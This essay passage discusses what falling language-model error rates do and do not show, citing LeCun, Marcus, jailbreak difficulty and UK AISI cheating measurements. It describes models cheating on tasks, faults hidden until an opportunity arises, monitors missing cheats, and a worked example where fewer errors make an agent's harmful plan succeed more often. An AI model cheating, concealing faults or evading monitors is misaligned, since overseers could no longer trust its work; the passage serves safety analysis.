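Falling error rates most weaken the claim that language models are unreliable by design and will stay so. LeCun's formula is the most exact version of that claim, and it is hard to reconcile with task horizons that grow tenfold a year. Falling error rates do less to weaken Marcus's more modest claim that people cannot tell in advance when a model will fail, because average success has improved faster than consistency.

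Falling error rates also weaken the claim that developers cannot remove a fault they have noticed. Hallucination rates have dropped sharply, the best-defended models take far more effort to jailbreak, and OpenAI's latest models rarely cheat on Gray Swan's tasks. Anyone who cited the older failures as proof that present methods don't work should now be less confident.

The claims that survive falling error rates concern failures that those rates don't count. These include faults in work that nobody can grade, where Greenblatt expected overselling to persist, and faults that a system hides until it has an opportunity. UK AISI also treats its measured cheating rates as lower bounds, because its automated monitor may miss some cases. According to The Decoder, the institute has warned that the consequences could grow even if the rate stays constant, since more capable models could find cheats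 that are harder to detect and do more harm.

Fewer mistakes can also make an agent with a harmful aim more dangerous. Suppose an agent adopts a harmful plan on one task in a hundred, and the plan takes 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. At an error rate of 1% per step, the plan succeeds 37% of the time, so about 3.7 tasks in a thousand end in harm. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would make the agent much better at its ordinary work, but the harmful plan would then succeed 90% of the time, and about 9 tasks in a thousand would end in harm. To keep the rate of harm from rising, the developer would have to make harmful plans about 60% less frequent, and a benchmark that counts only completed tasks could not show whether that had happened.
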